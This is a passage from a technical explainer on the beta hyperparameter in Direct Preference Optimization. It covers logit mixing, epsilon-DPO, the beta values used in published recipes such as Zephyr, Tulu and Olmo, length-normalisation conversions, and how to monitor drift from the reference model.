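Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy to a smaller beta. In the earlier three-response example, applying the formula with λ = 2 to the ideal policy at beta 1 gives exactly the ideal policy at beta 0.5.

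Language models can't apply this formula directly, because rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda h_{\pi} + (1-\lambda) h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Token mixing only approximates the exact formula, because each token's probability ignores what could follow it. Suppose responses have two tokens. The reference model gives AX, AY, BX and BY a probability of 0.25 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. With λ = 2, the exact formula gives AX 61%, but token mixing gives it only 49%. Both models start with A half the time, so the mixture does too, even though A leads to the response the trained policy favors most.

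The approximation was close to retraining in two tests with reinforcement learning. The first rewarded T5-small for summaries with a length between 40 and 50. Token mixing and retraining produced similar rewards and similar distributions of length. The second trained T5-Large on TL;DR summaries at beta 0.1, then used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate betas from 0.2 to 0.01. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the win rates generally agreed with those of retrained models, even at the highest values of λ. A beta below 0.1 was better with both token mixing and retraining.

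There is much less evidence on token mixing for DPO models. Liu and colleagues applied it to Zephyr, which its developers had trained with DPO at beta 0.1, but didn't compare the results with DPO models retrained at other betas. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1, and started to lose coherence at λ = 10. Setting λ to 10 corresponds to a beta of 0.01, at which Liu, Liu and Cohan's retrained Mistral model had its best score. The two models aren't identical and this is only one prompt, but it is a reason not to assume that token mixing predicts how a model retrained with DPO at a much lower beta would behave. Large values of λ also magnify any distortion from training. If DPO has lowered the end-of-sequence token's log-probability by 10 nats, setting λ to 10 lowers it by roughly 100.

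Token mixing happens after training, so it doesn't reweight pairs or change step sizes. It therefore tests the effect of moving towards or away from the reference model more cleanly than the other methods do. However, it requires running two models for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising betas and then retraining only at those. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) proposes building the same control into a single model to avoid running two.

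### Testing nearby betas during training

ε-DPO uses token mixing inside the training loop to decide whether each pair's beta should go up or down. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the following procedure for each step:

1. Take a slightly smaller beta, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε). With beta and ε both at 0.01, these are 0.0099 and 0.0101.
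2. Estimate the policy at each of these betas by mixing the current policy's logits with the reference model's, using λ = 1 + ε for the smaller beta and λ = 1 − ε for the larger one.
3. Compute the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses under the two estimated policies and the current one.
4. If the gap grows steadily as beta falls, use the smaller beta for this pair. If it grows steadily as beta rises, use the larger one. Otherwise leave beta alone.
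5. Update the policy, then make the batch's average beta the starting value for the next step.

DPO already runs both models on every pair, so the estimates need no extra passes. But computing the reference model's part in advance is less practical than in DPO. For a 600-token pair and a vocabulary of 100,000, it means storing 60 million logits instead of one number.

Differentiating the mixed log-probabilities shows what the test measures. When ε is small, a pair gets the smaller beta if

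$$\Delta > K_w - K_l$$

where K is the sum, over the tokens of a response, of the KL divergence between the policy's and reference model's predictions for the next token. If the exact formula for whole responses replaced token mixing, the K terms would vanish, and the test would only ask whether the margin is positive.

K is a sum over tokens, so a longer preferred response tends to favour the larger beta. In the four example pairs that Lee and colleagues print, beta rises in the two where the preferred response is longer and falls in the two where it is shorter. Four pairs are weak evidence, but they are a reason to check whether the test partly measures length.

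Lee and colleagues find that the pairs for which ε-DPO raises beta have smaller implicit reward margins on average, so it tends to adjust beta in the opposite direction from β-DPO. They argue that margins are a poor guide to quality. In one pair with a very high margin, the user asks about the singer Bessie Smith, and the preferred response only offers links while the rejected one attempts an answer. β-DPO would raise beta for this pair even though the label looks wrong.

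The benchmark results favour ε-DPO, though not everywhere. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are again corrected for length, and Arena-Hard is another benchmark with a language model as judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 26.0% | 12.6% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% | 16.3% | 32.6% |
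| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% | 21.0% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 46.4% | 17.2% | 36.7% |

Lee and colleagues searched four learning rates and three values of ε for their own method, with an initial beta of 0.01. They took the DPO scores and the best beta for DPO from the SimPO paper, so the baseline's beta was tuned, but DPO wasn't rerun under the same conditions. Scores can differ considerably between papers. β-DPO's paper reports 21.0% for DPO on Mistral and 23.6% for β-DPO. Both scores are below the DPO baseline in this table, although both papers say they follow SimPO's set-up.

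Lee and colleagues credit the gains to controlling beta separately for each pair, but the adjustments seem too small to explain them. At the chosen ε of 0.01, the betas in a batch differ by at most about 2%, so the method barely reweights pairs within a batch. Changes to the shared starting value, however, can accumulate over training. If the method selects the smaller beta for 70% of pairs and the larger for 30% at every step, one pass over 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 lowers beta from 0.01 to about 0.0016. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly by lowering beta for all pairs during training. A run that followed the same schedule but used a single beta for all pairs at each step would test this, but the experiments don't include one.

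Lee and colleagues also examined the trade-off with drift by training Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF at betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 with one shared learning rate. An automated judge, PairRM, compared the answers with the dataset's preferred responses. At the same KL divergence, ε-DPO did better than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model. The advantage they claim over DPO is a higher best win rate, but a falling beta could produce this by letting the policy move further along much the same trade-off curve.

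## Values of beta in published training recipes

Most developers who publish a DPO recipe set beta to 0.1 or 5. A beta of 5 is usually the weaker penalty, because developers use it with a version of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.

### Two values that developers copied

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained a 7B chat model on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.1, which was also Rafailov and colleagues' default. A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, reused these settings for Tülu 2 and were surprised that they worked for models of up to 70 billion parameters. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took its settings from Tülu 2. Because these three reports repeat one choice, their agreement is little evidence that 0.1 is best. In its 2024 report on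 Llama 3, Meta also gives a beta of 0.1, but with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses, weighted at 0.2.

A beta of 5 spread in a similar way. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared standard DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO on UltraFeedback, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) describe models trained with the same loss and a beta of 5.

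| Recipe or default | Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, Tunstall and colleagues | Standard | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | Starting model |
| Tülu 2, 7B to 70B, Ivison and colleagues | Standard | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | Starting model |
| *OLMo*, 7B | Standard | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | Starting model |
| Llama 3 | Standard, plus supervised loss | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | – | Starting model |
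| *Tulu 3*, 8B | Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | Starting model |
| *Tulu 3*, 70B | Length-normalised | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | Starting model |
| *LFM2 Technical Report* | Length-normalised variants | 5 | – | – | – |
| *Olmo 3*, Think 7B | Length-normalised | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Starting model |
| *Olmo 3*, Think 32B | Length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | Starting model |
| *Olmo 3*, Instruct 7B | Length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | Starting model |
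| *Limite 1B* | Length-normalised | 5 | – | – | Starting model |
| Hugging Face's DPO Trainer, default | Standard | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | Starting model |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | – | Automatic, or 0 to 2 | Automatic | Automatic | – |

Other libraries and services also use values close to 0.1. Thinking Machines suggests starting at 0.1, the low end of Cerebras's typical range.

The reference model is nearly always the starting model. For *Limite 1B*, the starting model is a "soup", an average of several models' parameters. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains OLMo 2 7B at a beta of 5 and computes the reference log-probabilities in advance.

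### Converting beta under length normalisation

In the length-normalised loss, beta multiplies the average log-ratio per token. The weight on the summed log-ratio is therefore

$$\beta_{\text{standard}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{normalised}}}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. A beta of 5 corresponds to 0.1 for a 50-token response, 0.017 for a 300-token response and 0.001 for a 5,000-token reasoning trace. For any response longer than 50 tokens, the newer recipes thus penalise drift less than Zephyr's did.

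For a pair of 300-token responses, the gradient weight falls to a tenth of its starting value at a margin of about 177 nats with a normalised beta of 5, compared with 29 nats with a standard beta of 0.1. The newer recipes therefore use a lower effective beta, in line with Liu, Liu and Cohan, who found in a sweep that 0.1 was too large for two 7B models.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts beta explicitly. It averages the two response lengths in each pair, takes the median of those averages over the training set, and multiplies a standard beta of 0.05 by that median. If the median is 300 tokens, the normalised beta is 15. Matching Zephyr's 0.1 at that length would require a normalised beta of 30, six times the usual 5.

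The conversion is exact only when both responses have the same length. Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and beta is 5. The weights on their summed log-ratios are then 0.0125 and 0.025, and no single standard beta gives both. If training lowers both log-probabilities by 10 nats, the standard loss doesn't change, but the length-normalised loss falls from 0.693 to 0.633. When preferred responses are longer, as they often are, length normalisation therefore slightly favours making both responses less likely.

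*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized", which is wrong for the standard loss. But its experiments use the length-normalised version, with a beta of 5 for seven open models and 0.5 for OLMo 2 1B. On a 300-token response, a length-normalised beta of 0.5 is equivalent to a standard beta of about 0.0017.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) raises beta to 2.0 when testing a length-normalised version of its method, because normalisation weakens beta. That version did clearly worse on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. But for a 300-token response, 2.0 is equivalent to a beta of about 0.007 without normalisation, so the low effective beta could explain some of the drop.

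### Why equal betas can produce different drift

Even after this conversion, two recipes with the same beta can move a policy by very different amounts if their learning rates differ. Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model was trained with a learning rate 12.5 times that of the 7B Think model, with the same beta and a single pass over the data for both. The optimizer also matters, as Kruzhilov's runs with plain gradient descent and Adam showed.

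*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models with AdamW at a beta of 0.05 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times Zephyr's. In one run, a 70B model ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising beta to 0.2 for that run solved the problem. The learning rate was unusually high, and a lower one might also have prevented the collapse, so this result doesn't establish that 0.05 is too low for 70B models.

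The starting model also affects the result. Zephyr 7B and the 7B version of Tülu 2 were trained with DPO using the same beta, learning rate, batch size, number of passes and preference dataset, but Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval were almost twice as long on average (2,721 against 1,437 in the benchmark's units). The two started from different base models and SFT data, so much of that gap may predate DPO.

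The source of the responses can also matter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset with *online DPO*, in which the current policy writes new responses and a judge picks the better and worse ones. Both runs started from the same 8B SFT model, which scored 80.2 on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. The score was 80.0 after ordinary DPO and 86.1 after online DPO. A beta tuned on a fixed dataset may not suit online DPO.

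### Recipes and studies that vary beta

Few recipes report how other values of beta perform. *Olmo 3* varies the learning rate and the number of preference pairs but keeps beta at 5. Olmo 3 builds its preference pairs with the method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which tries only beta values of 5 and 10 in its analysis experiments. *Apertus 1.5* includes beta in the hyperparameter sweeps in its appendix. *LIONs* (2024) varies beta at several dataset sizes and finds that the best value stays fairly constant.

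*GroupDPO* (2026) gives detailed numbers for a variant of DPO that compares groups of eight responses per prompt. It starts from Olmo 3's 7B Instruct SFT model and reports results at an earlier checkpoint and at the end of training. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Beta | Weight of supervised loss | Earlier checkpoint | Score at that checkpoint | Score at step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
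| 2 | 0 | Step 200 | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | Step 500 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 5 | 1 | Step 600 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 1 | Step 600 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 15 | 1 | Step 1,100 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

The supervised loss made the largest difference. Without it, the policy at beta 2 solved none of the problems by the end of training. With it, the earlier checkpoints scored within 0.6 points of one another at every beta, but by the end the policies at 2 and 5 had lost about 4 points and those at 10 and 15 at most 1.5. In these runs, a higher beta mainly protected against training too long, and stopping early worked about as well. The exact values may not carry over to ordinary DPO.

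Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest search, in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on Olmo 3's Instruct preference data. They tested every size on a grid of three learning rates and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and extended the grid for some sizes.

For the 4B model, the best combination of beta and learning rate scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, a gap that implies a win rate of about 84.5% in direct comparisons. The best combination scored 176 points above the SFT model, and the worst scored about 119 points below it.

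A beta of 0.01 gave the best average over all eleven benchmarks at every model size. This is equivalent to a length-normalised beta of 5 for 500-token responses, so the result is broadly compatible with Olmo 3's own setting. However, 0.01 was the lowest value in the shared grid, so a lower one might have done better.

The best settings also depended on the preference data. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback, the combination of beta and learning rate that had worked best on Olmo 3's data was the worst of the nine for the 8B and 14B models. This is strong evidence against copying these settings from another recipe without testing them, although each combination had only one training run.

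### Monitoring drift in practice

Practitioners need to measure drift, since beta doesn't determine it. The most direct measure is the KL divergence from the reference model, estimated from responses sampled from the policy at temperature 1 on held-out prompts. Reporting it both per response and per token is useful because the total can rise just from responses getting longer. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 300 tokens.

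The log-probability of the preferred responses takes less computation to track, because DPO already computes it. Hugging Face's trainer logs it as "logps/chosen" and the corresponding implicit reward as "rewards/chosen". The logged reward includes beta, so in standard DPO a value of −0.5 means that the preferred response's log-probability is 5 nats below the reference model's at beta 0.1, but 50 nats below at beta 0.01. A falling value is a reason to check the policy's outputs, but it doesn't prove damage.

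Response length is easy to measure and often changes during DPO. DPO increased the average length of Tülu 2's AlpacaEval answers by 15% for the 7B model and 40% for the 70B model. Olmo 3 limited this growth through the data instead of beta. It kept chat and multi-turn pairs only if their two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the less verbose model performed better after the next stage, reinforcement learning.

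Responses can also get shorter. *Apertus 1.5* reports that online DPO alone made the 70B model's responses short and brittle, so its developers ran ordinary DPO first. Together, the two stages raised the average length from 253 to 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, while instruction-following scores stayed within one point. It is still worth reading a sample of full responses, because an average length can hide a few that never stop.

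Held-out tasks can reveal damage that chat benchmarks miss. Tülu 2's 70B model gained 8.5 points on AlpacaEval after DPO but lost 17.8 on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data was mostly English. Scores on different tasks can also peak at different amounts of preference data. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising.

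Developers publish much more about their models' outputs than about drift from the reference model. Ivison and colleagues report response length and results on held-out tasks, but neither KL divergence nor the log-probability of preferred responses. *Olmo 3* likewise reports benchmark scores and length for its DPO stage, and plots KL divergence for a later reinforcement learning run. KL measurements for DPO come mainly from controlled experiments such as Kruzhilov's. Readers of the recipes therefore can't easily tell how far these models moved from the reference model with a beta of 0.1 or 5.

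Validation loss is a poor substitute for these measurements, partly because its scale depends on beta. Even with beta fixed, Mahadik and colleagues found in a comparison of learning rates that the correlation between lower loss and better benchmark scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. They recommend using several chat benchmarks to choose settings and checking whether performance drops on other tasks.

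They also found that comparing settings doesn't always require a full run. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4B model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end, while the setting that had been best for the 1.7B model was the worst.
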